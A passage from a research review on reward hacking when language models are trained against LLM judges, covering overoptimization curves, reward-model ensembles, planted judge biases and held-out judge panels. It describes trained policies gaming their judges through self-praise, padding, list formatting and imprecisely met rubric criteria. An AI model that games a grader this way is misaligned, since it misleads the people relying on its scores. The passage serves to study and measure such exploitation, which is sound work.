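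### How often papers reuse the training judge

Apparently no one has published a count of how often papers measure their reported gains with the same judge that supplied the reward. Gupta and Joshi recommend that papers identify the evaluation grader separately, but they do not count how many do. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) classifies methods by features such as the source of their criteria and their training algorithm, but not by who evaluates the result. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026), a review of research on text generation, looks at whether papers validate LLM judges against humans, which is a different question.

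The nearest count is in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), which found that 36 of 49 studies used a judge from OpenAI's GPT family and 27 used only that family. The review warns that a judge may miss errors made by a model of its own family because the two have the same gaps in knowledge. It does not count the studies that had trained a model against the judge they used.

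The table below tallies eleven works from 2026 and is not an estimate for the field. It includes *How2Everything* (2026), which trains models to write instructions for practical tasks. A dash means the judge-based evaluation compared here includes no human or exact-answer check of the trained policy.

| Work | Training judge | Evaluating judge | Shared judge or family | Human or exact-answer check |
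|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rubric-Grounded RL* | One LLM judge | The same judge, on new prompts | Same judge | No human agreement measured |
| *Autorubric* | Gemini 3 Flash | The same judge, plus an inconclusive check with another | Same judge | — |
| Su | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | Same judge | Reference match |
| *How2Everything* | How2Judge | How2Judge, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Same judge for one of three scores | — |
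| Yue and Vance | Several, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Answer key plus a Sonnet audit | Same judge in the Sonnet runs | Answer key; humans agreed with 93% of audited items |
| *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* | Qwen2.5-3B or GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B | Same family in the GPT-OSS runs | — |
| *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* | Qwen3 judges | GPT-OSS-120B | Different families, but the evaluator labelled the judges' training data | — |
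| *QUBRIC* | Several, including 32B and 235B models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Sonnet 4 in the main experiments) | Different family for the 32B and 235B judges | — |
| Yang and colleagues | A weaker judge | A stronger judge | Different families | — |
| *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* | A judge with an expert-derived rubric | OpenCompass judge and Mistral-7B | Different family for Mistral-7B | Retrieval scores only |
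| *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* | An evaluator LLM | None | None | Ground-truth answers |

In four of the eleven papers, the training judge also produced at least one evaluation score, and in a fifth it did so for some runs. Reusing the judge does less harm when the paper also reports an independent measure, such as Su's reference match or the external judges in *How2Everything*. Some papers outside the table also acknowledge the problem. *RLearner-LLM* (2026) notes a "circular-evaluation risk" because one small model both scored its training pairs and measured its results, and it adds comparisons by GPT-4o-mini as an outside check.

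### What the training score can establish

The best argument for reporting the training judge's score is that it shows whether optimisation took place and adds no cost, since it is already computed during training. In *Autorubric*, judging 50 steps of training cost about $12. If the score barely moved, a low exploitation rate may only mean that the policy learned little. Yang and colleagues used the training reward to rule this out.

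A yes-or-no judge's score, the share of answers it accepts, also limits the total exploitation rate, because every exploited output is an accepted output. If a hardened judge accepts 4% of answers, at most 4% can be exploits. But at most 4% can be both correct and accepted, so a developer would hardly want to claim the low exploitation rate as a success.

The training judge's score is more useful when compared with another judge's. Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in either judge shifts its whole score curve, but cannot widen the gap between the two curves during training. In *How2Everything*, the scores of three policies rose by an average of 11.3 points under the training judge, 9.7 under GPT-5 and 8.0 under Gemini 2.5 Pro, so most of the gain also appeared under the other judges. The rest was not necessarily exploitation, because the judges differ in strictness. Gemini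 gave lower scores from the start, and its gains relative to those starting scores were larger than the training judge's for all three policies.

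## Synthetic gold rewards: experiments in which true quality is known by construction

An experimenter can choose the gold reward in advance, train a policy against a less reliable judge, and compare the two scores as training goes on. The gold reward can come from a large reward model or from a program with the right answers. In a related design, the experimenter plants a known flaw in a judge and watches the policy find it.

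### A large model in place of the human

A reward model, in the older sense, is a language model with an extra layer that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, with no written reasoning. Developers usually train one on human choices between pairs of answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let another model make the choices:

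1. They took an existing OpenAI reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score as true quality. This is the gold model.
2. A policy wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts. The gold model scored both, and the answer with the higher score counted as the preferred one. This gave 100,000 comparisons, of which they held back a tenth for validation.
3. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on these comparisons. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
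4. They optimized a policy against one proxy. The gold score had no influence on the policy.
5. They scored the policy's answers with both models and plotted the two scores against the policy's distance from its starting point.

On both scales, zero is the starting policy's average score, so a negative gold score means optimization has made the answers worse.

Gao and colleagues optimized against the proxy using reinforcement learning and best-of-*n* sampling. Best-of-*n* sampling draws *n* answers to a prompt and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, without changing the policy's weights. A larger *n* optimizes more strongly against the proxy. The resulting KL divergence from the original policy is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 5.9 nats for 1,000 answers and 10.0 nats for 60,000.

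One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, a proxy with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest, and the gold model gave that answer 0.48. Among 100 answers, the proxy scored one about a tornado highest, at 0.90, but the gold model gave it −0.34. Results for single prompts are erratic, but averaged over many prompts, the gold score rose and then fell as the number of answers grew, while the proxy score kept rising.

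### The shape of the curve

Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that the average gold score *R* follows a different curve for each method:

- Best-of-*n* sampling: *R* = *d*(*a* − *b d*)
- Reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*)

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the proxy, and the logarithm is natural. In the best-of-*n* curve, *a* is the slope at the start and *b* determines how quickly the curve bends downwards. Take *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25, both invented:

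| *d* | KL divergence (nats) | Answers drawn per prompt | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 150 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

The gold score peaks where its slope, *a* − 2*bd*, is zero. This happens at *d* = *a*/2*b*, or 2 here, where the score is *a*²/4*b*, or 1. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives *a*/2*b*, the distance at the peak, as the maximum score.) Past the peak, more searching lowers the gold score. The answer the proxy ranks highest out of 22,000 is no better than the one it ranks highest out of six.

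For reinforcement learning, the peak lies at *d* = e^(*a*/*b* − 1), and its height is *b* times that distance. Gao and colleagues could keep *a* constant across proxies of different sizes, while *b* shrank as the proxies grew. A larger proxy therefore gave a later and higher peak.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using only data up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has weaker support. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) fitted it to methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, with GPT-4's comparisons in place of the gold score. The formula fitted well, but a quadratic in *d* fitted about as well. A developer should therefore read the peak off the measured points and be wary of extrapolating far beyond them.

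Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to errors that appear as the policy's answers grow unlike those the proxy was trained on. If the proxy's only error were independent random noise added to the gold score, then under fairly mild assumptions the gold score would still rise whenever the proxy score rose, only by less.

### Comparing a defended judge with an undefended one

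To test a defence on such curves, an experimenter trains the same starting policy against each judge, using the same algorithm and range of KL divergence. The experimenter then compares the height and position of the gold peak and the slope after it. The constants below are invented values for the reinforcement learning formula.

| Judge | *a* | *b* | Peak gold score | Peak at *d* | Gold score at *d* = 10 | Slope at *d* = 10 |
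|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 1.000 | 0.50 | 1.36 | 2.7 | −1.51 | −0.65 |
| Defence A | 0.673 | 0.25 | 1.36 | 5.4 | 0.98 | −0.15 |
| Defence B | 1.000 | 0.40 | 1.79 | 4.5 | 0.79 | −0.32 |

Defence A only delays the exploit. Its curve is the undefended curve stretched to twice the width, so the policy reaches the same best quality at twice the distance and then declines in the same way. Under Defence B, the policy reaches a higher best quality than it did under the undefended judge.

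A comparison at *d* = 10 alone would favour Defence A, which has the higher gold score and the gentler slope there. The gentler slope is not extra evidence for A, because stretching a curve also flattens it. If the experiment had stopped at *d* = 5, the gold score under Defence A would still have been rising, with no sign of a decline. Under either defence, the gold score eventually drops below that of the untrained policy, at *d* = 14.8 for A and 12.2 for B. Under the formula, this happens whenever *b* is above zero, so in this setting a defence "holds" if its peak lies beyond the planned end of training.

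Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* sampling to reach the same proxy score, so distances on the horizontal axis are not comparable between the two methods. Even within one method, a policy can drift in ways that affect neither score. The gold score may therefore peak at a greater distance even though the exploit takes hold after as many training steps as before. Plotting gold scores against steps as well would reveal this. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, *d* grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so the two plots should normally agree.

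A KL penalty can make a defence look more effective than it is. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the penalty made the policy settle closer to the initial policy, as early stopping would have done, but did not change the gold score at a given distance. If a developer hardens a judge and also raises the penalty, the gold score may stop falling only because the policy no longer moves far enough from the initial policy to find the exploit. Gao and colleagues warn that their finding about the penalty may depend on their training settings.

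They also calculated the effect of retraining the proxy on fresh comparisons as the policy moves, which is one way of hardening a judge. With *k* rounds covering equal distances, the predicted gold score is *d*(*a* − *b* log *d* + *b* log *k*). Two rounds would double both the peak gold score and the distance at which it occurs, so retraining would improve the best achievable result as well as delay the exploit. They did not test this prediction, which assumes that every new proxy has the same *a* and *b* as the last.

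### Ensembles under a gold score

Ensembles were the first defence tested this way. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and trained five proxies on identical data with different random seeds. In some experiments they flipped a quarter of the gold model's labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

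With best-of-*n* sampling up to 12,500 answers, the gold score did not fall under the lowest-score rule or the variance penalty. It fell under the plain mean when the labels were noisy, since one proxy that scores an answer far too high can pull up the average. Over 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the two conservative rules reduced the fall but did not prevent it. Coste and colleagues eliminated it by adding a small KL penalty of 0.01. With a single proxy they needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final quality.

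The ensembles clearly helped, because with them a KL penalty one-twentieth the size was enough. But if a KL penalty works like early stopping, as Gao and colleagues found, true quality may not have fallen within 3,000 steps only because the fall was delayed.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, came to a less hopeful conclusion. They trained their reward models on human preferences (and, for one task, on human labels of factual consistency), so no score in their experiments was true by construction. They judged quality with a larger reward model trained on the same data and, separately, by prompting PaLM 2, a general language model from Google, to compare answers. They also tested more kinds of ensemble. In some, the members differed only in the random seed of the final training stage. In others, each member had its own pretraining, the first stage, in which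 a model learns from general text.

Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better: under reinforcement learning, the larger reward model's score often fell when the policy was optimized against a single model, but rarely when it was optimized against one of these ensembles. Even so, the policies found exploits that all five members rewarded, which taking the mean or minimum of their scores cannot correct. In a dialogue task, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with roughly 8% in the human preference data, where lists were no more common among preferred answers than among rejected ones. In a summarization task, the average summary doubled in length.

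The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement. In the synthetic design, any preference the gold model has for long answers counts as part of true quality, so it cannot show up as an exploit. Eisenstein and colleagues also trained each policy roughly to convergence, whereas Coste and colleagues measured scores during training, when a policy may not yet have found the highest reward available at that distance from the initial policy.

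Later studies reduced the compute that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced the fall in the gold score and found that one model with three output layers did about as well as three separate models. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites work in which LoRA ensembles, whose members differ in a small set of added weights, resisted exploitation better than ensembles whose members differ only in their output layers.

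Afrin and Shihab (2026) explain in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* why adding judges to an ensemble stops helping. If *J* judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, averaging them reduces the error only as much as *J*/(1 + (*J* − 1)*ρ*) independent judges would. With a correlation of 0.5, five judges are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to 1.98. Averaging can't remove the error that the judges share, and a policy that searches for high scores will find it. The shared error also produces no disagreement between the judges, so disagreement can't be used to detect it.

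### Planting a bias in a rubric judge

These experiments used reward models that return only a number, which some developers no longer use. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 replaces such models with a rubric-guided judge, with the policy itself acting as the judge, and that Kimi K3 uses a judge that writes a rubric and ranks answers in a tournament. The curves may look different for judges like these.

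CHERRL, the environment that Wang and colleagues built for rubric-based training, uses an LLM judge and plants one known bias in its reward:

reward = clean score + *α* × bonus

The clean score, from 0 to 1, comes from an ordinary rubric judge. The bonus is 1 if a second judge finds the planted feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. In the main experiments *α* was 0.5, so an answer with the feature and a clean score of 0.5 earned as much as a perfect answer without it. The policy was Qwen3-4B, and both judges were Qwen3.5-27B. Wang and colleagues tried four biases on each of two datasets, VerInstruct, which tests whether a model follows instructions, and HealthBench, which consists of health conversations.

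Wang and colleagues use two measurements to identify onset. The first is the average gap between the reward and the clean score. Because the bonus is either 0 or 0.5, a gap of 0.08 means that 16% of answers have the planted feature. The second is the share of answers with a reward of at least 0.99 that have the feature. They smooth both measurements over five steps and define onset as the first step at which both pass their thresholds. They repeat this for 12 pairs of thresholds, with gaps from 0.08 to 0.12 and shares from 15% to 30%, and report the most common onset step and the full range.

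| Planted bias | What earns the bonus | Onset on VerInstruct | Onset on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | Particular words, such as "empower" or "feel free" | 116 (115–161) | 91 (91–95) |
| Tone | Good wishes and reassuring closing phrases | None | 68 (68–79) |
| Self-praise | Claims that the answer is good | 478 (478–492) | 460 (460–466) |
| Format | A fixed three-part structure | 301 (301–443) | None |

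A developer who trained for 400 steps would have seen no sustained exploitation of self-praise on either dataset. In two of the eight settings, tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench, the policy never exploited the bias, even though the judge was flawed by design. Wang and colleagues suggest that the rewarded behaviour was too rare in those tasks for the policy to discover it in time.

Changing *α* shows what a partly successful defence would do. For the lexical bias on HealthBench, onset came at step 70 with *α* at 1.0, at step 91 with 0.5 and at step 133 with 0.3. Lowering *α* from 1.0 to 0.3 cut the judge's undeserved preference by 70% but did not quite double the time to onset. For the format bias on VerInstruct, the same reduction delayed onset only from step 262 to step 316. Weakening the bias delayed the exploit in both cases but did not prevent it.

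The reasons some biases take longer to find are less clear. Wang and colleagues measured how often each feature appeared in successful answers compared with unsuccessful ones during the first 60 steps. Within each dataset, features more closely tied to success had earlier onsets, presumably because training reinforced them along with the good answers that contained them. The pattern is weaker between datasets. With *α* at 0.3, the HealthBench lexical feature was less closely tied to success than the VerInstruct format feature, but its onset came 183 steps earlier.

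The main strength of the design is that it lets researchers attribute an effect to a single bias. After training on HealthBench without a planted bias, the policy scored 47.4 on that benchmark, up from 42.8 before training. With the self-praise bonus as the only intended change to the set-up, it scored 36.1. The bonus is therefore the most likely cause of the 11-point difference, although a single pair of runs can also differ by chance. Wang and colleagues also used the recorded onsets to evaluate an agent that reads training logs for signs of hacking.

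The design could also test for displacement if an experimenter planted two biases, hardened the judge against one, and checked whether the policy started exploiting the other. Wang and colleagues planted only one bias in each run and left combinations for later work.

Real judges have biases that nobody has listed, and CHERRL cannot show how a policy would exploit them. Its clean score is also a weaker reference than Gao and colleagues' gold score, because it is part of the reward. If the clean judge has flaws, training rewards the policy for exploiting them, and the clean score rises when it does. The gap used to find the onset avoids this problem because the clean score cancels out. However, the gap measures only the effect of the planted feature, not the total exploitation rate, and it also counts good answers that happen to contain the feature.

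Two of the researchers scored answers from 24 randomly chosen steps to check the clean judge. Their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average, which is reasonably close, but an average over all runs cannot show whether the judge's errors increasingly favour the policy as training continues.

### Exact answers as the gold reward

When a task has a known answer, the experimenter can hide the answer key instead of a model. An LLM judge supplies the reward, while a short program checks each final answer against the key and records the result without showing it to the policy. The total exploitation rate is the share of outputs that the judge accepts even though the final answer doesn't match the key. Wang did this with grade-school maths problems and concluded that judges are easy to exploit when they are asked to grade solutions without examples. Lyu and colleagues used the same method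 to count wrong answers that pass the judge, and Yue and Vance used it with an answer key for short factual questions.

An answer key checks only the final answer, so a policy can't raise its score through length or a confident tone alone. But the key can credit a lucky guess that follows bad reasoning. And if a policy learns to surround correct answers with padding and self-praise because the judge rewards them, the key still marks every one of those responses as good.

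Exact-answer experiments give the most trustworthy measurements, but their larger limitation is that they cover the tasks where developers least need an LLM judge. A defence that stops a judge from accepting wrong sums may not protect a judge that has to assess whether a warning in medical advice is prominent enough.

### When the gold model is itself wrong

A gold reward model has flaws too. In the riddle experiment, the gold model gave 0.48 to "A sponge" and 0.55 to an answer that began by calling a pothole "a structural vulnerability". Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out the difference between the gold labels and what people want. A policy trained for long enough might learn to exploit flaws in the gold model as well as the proxy.

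The gold model's errors are likely to make a defence look better than it is. A proxy trained on the gold model's labels can learn its mistakes, and when a policy exploits a mistake that both models make, the gold score rises with the proxy score. Eisenstein and colleagues saw something similar with human labels. They found more reward hacking when they evaluated with PaLM 2, which had not been trained on their preference data, than with the large reward model that had.

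Random errors in the gold score cause a different problem, because they can look like errors that all the judges share. An experimenter estimates a judge's error by subtracting the gold score from the judge's score. If the gold score for an answer is 0.3 too high, every judge in an ensemble appears to be 0.3 too low on that answer. Afrin and Shihab show that a second reference with independent errors can separate gold-score errors from shared judge errors, and that the two references should work in different ways, such as an exact checker and a held-out judge. Two related language models would probably share some of their mistakes.

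The objection weakens the evidence from a success more than the evidence from a failure. In the synthetic design, the proxy has to imitate a labeller that is always consistent, has no hidden intentions, and is itself a language model. Human preferences are harder to imitate in each of these respects. If the gold score falls when a policy is optimised against a hardened proxy, the defence has failed at the easier task, whether or not the gold model's judgements are good. If the gold score does not fall, the defence has stopped the policy from exploiting differences between the proxy and the gold model over the distance tested, but flaws that both models share remain untested.

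## Scoring the trained policy with held-out judges

A developer who trains a model to answer medical questions usually has neither an answer key nor a gold model. The nearest substitute is a held-out judge, which scores the trained policy but was not used to reward it during training. Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data and evaluation company Scale AI, trained the same policy against a weak judge and a strong one, then graded the results with three held-out judges.

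### Two training judges and one panel

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Two of the four main runs used medical prompts and two used science prompts, and each prompt had its own rubric. In each domain, GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward for one run and GPT-OSS-120B for the other, with all other training settings the same. On the untrained policy's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the held-out judges' majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both domains. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B is a form of hardening, so the paired runs also test a defence.

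The held-out panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every 25 steps, the policy answered 300 test prompts, and the training judge and the panel graded the answers using the same instructions, rubrics and weights. Any difference between the judge's and the panel's scores therefore comes from how they apply the criteria.

When the policy was trained with the weak judge, that judge's score rose sharply in both domains, while the panel's rose much less and then levelled off. In the medical run, the panel's score rose from 0.25 before training to 0.38 at step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. When the policy was trained with the strong judge, the judge's and panel's scores stayed close together.

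### The exploitation rate

To separate what training adds from the judge's initial mistakes, Mahmoud and colleagues look only at credit that the policy has just gained:

1. At each checkpoint, list the criteria that the training judge marks as met.
2. Remove those it also marked as met for the same prompt at the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. The remaining criteria are newly credited.
3. Among these, find the criteria that all three panel members mark as not met.
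4. Add up the weights of the rejected criteria over all prompts, and divide by the total weight of the newly credited ones.

The exploitation rate is Σ*wNJ* / Σ*wN*, where *w* is a criterion's weight, *N* is 1 if the criterion is newly credited and 0 otherwise, and *J* is 1 if the whole panel rejects it and 0 otherwise.

Take an invented rubric for a question about a sprained ankle:

| Criterion | Weight | Training judge, last checkpoint | Training judge, now | Panel members who accept it now |
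|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends rest and ice | 3 | Not met | Met | 3 |
| Explains when to see a doctor, and why | 4 | Not met | Met | 0 |
| Recommends compression and elevation | 2 | Not met | Met | 1 |
| Warns against heat at first | 1 | Not met | Met | 0 |
| Uses plain language | 2 | Met | Met | 0 |
| Gives the usual recovery time | 3 | Not met | Not met | 0 |

The newly credited criteria have a total weight of 10. All three panel members reject the ones about seeing a doctor and avoiding heat, which together weigh 5, so the exploitation rate is 50%. The plain-language criterion doesn't count, even though the whole panel rejects it, because the training judge had already credited it at the previous checkpoint. The compression criterion doesn't count as an error because one panel member accepts it. If a majority were enough to reject a criterion, the rate would be 70%.

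In the four runs, the rates were:

| Domain | Weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) | Strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Late in the weak-judge medical run, about two-thirds of the newly credited weight was for criteria that every panel member rejected. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, earned higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

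This rate is a share of newly gained credit, while the total exploitation rate is a share of all outputs. It can be high even when the policy is gaining very little new credit, and a criterion that loses credit at one checkpoint and regains it at the next counts as new again. The rate can also rise without any new exploit, because mistakes make up a larger share of the new credit once real improvement slows. Showing that the answers got worse therefore requires evidence beyond a rising rate.

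Some of that evidence comes from HealthBench, where physicians wrote the rubrics and GPT-4.1, which was not on the panel, did the grading. When the policy was trained with the weak judge, its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The paper reports this loss as 25% of the earlier gain, but its scores give 19%. When the policy was trained with the strong judge, its score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was 0.316 at step 450. The decline with the weak judge was modest, and the policy still ended well above its starting score. But a developer watching only GPT-4o-mini's score would have had no reason to stop at step 200. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so some of the difference between the judges could be chance.

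### The same judges without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for faults in the rubric itself, using the medical run with the strong judge. They had the panel compare the trained policy's answers with the untrained model's, both with and without the rubric. When judging without the rubric, each judge rated both answers from 1 to 7 on completeness, factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety, and then gave an overall rating. The judges rated each pair in both orders so that a preference for the first answer would cancel out.

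With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same three models preferred the untrained one on 78.4%. On 432 of the 500 prompts, neither comparison ended in a tie, and the majority verdicts were:

| | Without the rubric, untrained model better | Without the rubric, trained policy better |
|---|---|---|
| With the rubric, untrained model better | 51 | 8 |
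| With the rubric, trained policy better | 304 | 69 |

On 304 prompts (70%), the panel preferred the trained policy when judging with the rubric and the untrained model when judging without it. Training raised the average rating for completeness by 1.07 points, but lowered the ratings for conciseness by 2.91, relevance by 1.10, factual correctness by 0.85 and overall quality by 1.02.

The content of the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Less than 9% rewarded it for being correct or for leaving out unwanted material. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoids" criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

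A new judge using the old rubric therefore can't reveal an exploit of the rubric. In the ankle example, an answer could meet all six criteria and still advise the patient to go running the next morning. Every judge that applied the rubric correctly would give it full marks, and the exploitation rate would be zero.

Even without the rubric, however, the panel was grading against the faults that the researchers suspected, so its verdict is not neutral. The instructions told the judges to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Two of the five dimensions, conciseness and relevance, also penalise padding.

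Another reason for caution about the drop in factual correctness is that the number of incorrect claims tended to rise as the policy met more "contains" criteria on a given prompt (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of claims that were incorrect did not (−0.01). A judge that counts errors will mark down a longer answer even if each statement in it is as reliable as before. Some readers might prefer the more complete answer, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not ask human readers to compare the two.

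They repeated the comparison on HealthBench, whose rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to "avoids" criteria. The panel switched from the trained policy to the untrained model on 33% of prompts, and the overall rating fell by only 0.24. This fits the idea that one-sided rubrics cause the problem, although HealthBench also has different prompts and human-written criteria.

A judge without a rubric can also share the preference that the policy exploits. Wang and colleagues found an example when they deliberately added a bonus for self-praise to the reward for following instructions. The policy trained with the bonus scored 23.7 on an instruction-following benchmark, compared with 33.3 for a policy trained without it. On Arena-Hard, where an LLM compares pairs of answers, the self-praising policy scored higher, at 10.5 compared with 8.5. A developer who used only Arena-Hard would have picked the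 policy that had learned to exploit the judge.

Yang and colleagues scored the policy on rubrics that shared no criteria with the training rubrics, using both the training judge and a stronger judge. In the medical run without a defence, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The widening gap points to errors by the training judge, since both judges used the same criteria. The decline in the stronger judge's score could come from exploits of the training judge, the training rubric or both.

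Yang and colleagues also read the late answers and found that many were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, so the decline was probably not just an artefact of the stronger judge. But new rubrics can have the same gaps as old ones. Under the strong judge, the HealthBench score of Mahmoud and colleagues' medical policy rose by almost half, even though the panel rated its answers slightly worse overall when judging without the rubric.

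### Whether the exploits moved

The strong judge had a lower exploitation rate, but the policy could still have moved from exploiting one kind of judging error to exploiting another. Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave credit and the whole panel rejected it. For each case, GPT-5.4 wrote a sentence explaining how the judge had failed, and a smaller model sorted the sentences into three types of error: crediting compound criteria that were only partly met (36.0%), crediting content that was not stated (34.6%) and matching imprecisely, such as accepting the right general topic (29.4%).

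The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of the three types was nearly the same for both judges, in both domains and throughout training. This is evidence against displacement between the types, because if the stronger judge had pushed the policy from one type to another, the mix should have shifted towards the types that this judge was worst at catching.

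The evidence is coarse, though, because the researchers told GPT-5.4 to describe only the logical structure of each failure, not its content. Suppose a policy stops inventing references and starts adding vague disclaimers. If the judge accepts both because they are on the right topic, both count as imprecise matching, and the mix of failure types stays the same even though the policy has found a new exploit. The runs also trained a separate policy against each judge from the start. A policy that had already learned to exploit the weak judge might respond differently if a developer then switched to the strong one.

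Exploits could also have moved from the judge to the rubric. The overall rating given without the rubric fell in all four runs, but it fell less under the strong judge, by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science. So the strong judge limited the loss of quality. Exploits of the rubric could still have increased, because the weak judge's figures combine harm from judging errors with harm from the rubric's omissions.

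### The self-internalization gap

Panels are expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no judge. The self-internalization gap compares how the policy writes when it has the rubric in front of it with how it writes without one:

1. Put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sample ten answers to each of 300 prompts.
2. Calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to each answer with the rubric in its instructions.
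3. Calculate the same average for the same answers with the rubric removed.
4. Subtract the figure with the rubric from the figure without it, and average over all answers.

The result is normally negative, because the policy wrote these answers with the rubric. Suppose the average log-probability is −0.9 with the rubric and −1.3 without it. The gap is −0.4, which means that a typical token is about 1.5 times as probable when the policy has the rubric. If training brings the gap to −0.1, the policy writes without the rubric much more like it does with it. With its sign flipped, the gap estimates the KL divergence per token between the policy's outputs with and without the rubric.

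The answers written with the rubric are a good target. On medical prompts, the panel gave even the untrained model 0.75 when the model had the rubric, about twice the best score a model trained against the weak judge reached without the rubric. Scores with the rubric stayed high throughout training, so the gap did not close merely because the target got worse.

Within each of the four runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because any two curves that rise early in training will correlate strongly. The timing of the peaks is a better test. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The weak judge's score kept rising until the end or very near it, so it didn't indicate when the panel's score had peaked. Longer answers don't explain the pattern, since answers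 grew most under the weak judge, where the gap stopped closing.

Choosing a checkpoint by the gap had only a small practical benefit in these runs. Across the three sizes of policy trained against the weak medical judge, the checkpoints chosen this way scored at most 0.13% below the panel's best score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below for those chosen by the training judge's score.

The measure also depends on the rubric, even though it needs no judge. Under the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the last checkpoint, yet the panel preferred the untrained model when judging without the rubric. The gap can help a developer notice that a policy has stopped getting better at following a rubric, but not that the rubric rewards the wrong things.

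### Choosing a panel

Mahmoud and colleagues count exploitation only when all three judges reject a criterion, so they describe their rates as lower bounds. This rule can make a defence look more effective than it is, because an exploit that fools even one judge is not counted. A test of a defence should therefore also report the majority rate. If the unanimous rate falls but the majority rate does not, the policy may have moved to exploits that fool part of the panel.

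Family overlap makes this problem worse. The two training judges and GPT-5.4 all come from OpenAI. If they share a weakness, GPT-5.4 alone can keep an exploit out of the unanimous count, but under majority voting the other two judges can outvote it. A developer can avoid the overlap by leaving the training judge's family off the panel.

However, choosing judges from different companies does not make them independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, mostly on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The models' errors had a correlation of about 0.44 within families, only slightly above the 0.39 between families. Among the OpenAI, Google and Anthropic flagships, the pairwise correlations were 0.52 to 0.60. By the formula for averaging correlated judges, three such models are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. This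 figure is only a rough guide to Mahmoud and colleagues' panel, which uses newer models on a more complex task.

Kohli also found that five judges provided 90% of the independent information that nine did, and that the best single judge did about as well as the full panel or better. A single good judge may therefore be enough for an average score, but a developer needs human labels to know which judge is best.

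Mahmoud and colleagues compared their judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 labels in each domain. They used macro-F1, which here runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to criteria that the experts passed and criteria that they failed:

| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak training judge) | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong training judge) | 80.2 | 80.1 |
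| Individual panel members | 79.7 to 80.9 | 79.4 to 81.3 |
| Unanimous panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The strong training judge matched the experts about as well as the panel did, so when that judge and the panel disagree, the panel is not clearly right. Some of the 15% to 28% exploitation measured under the strong judge may therefore be the panel's error. The results for the weak judge are more reliable, because the panel agreed with the experts noticeably better than that judge did.

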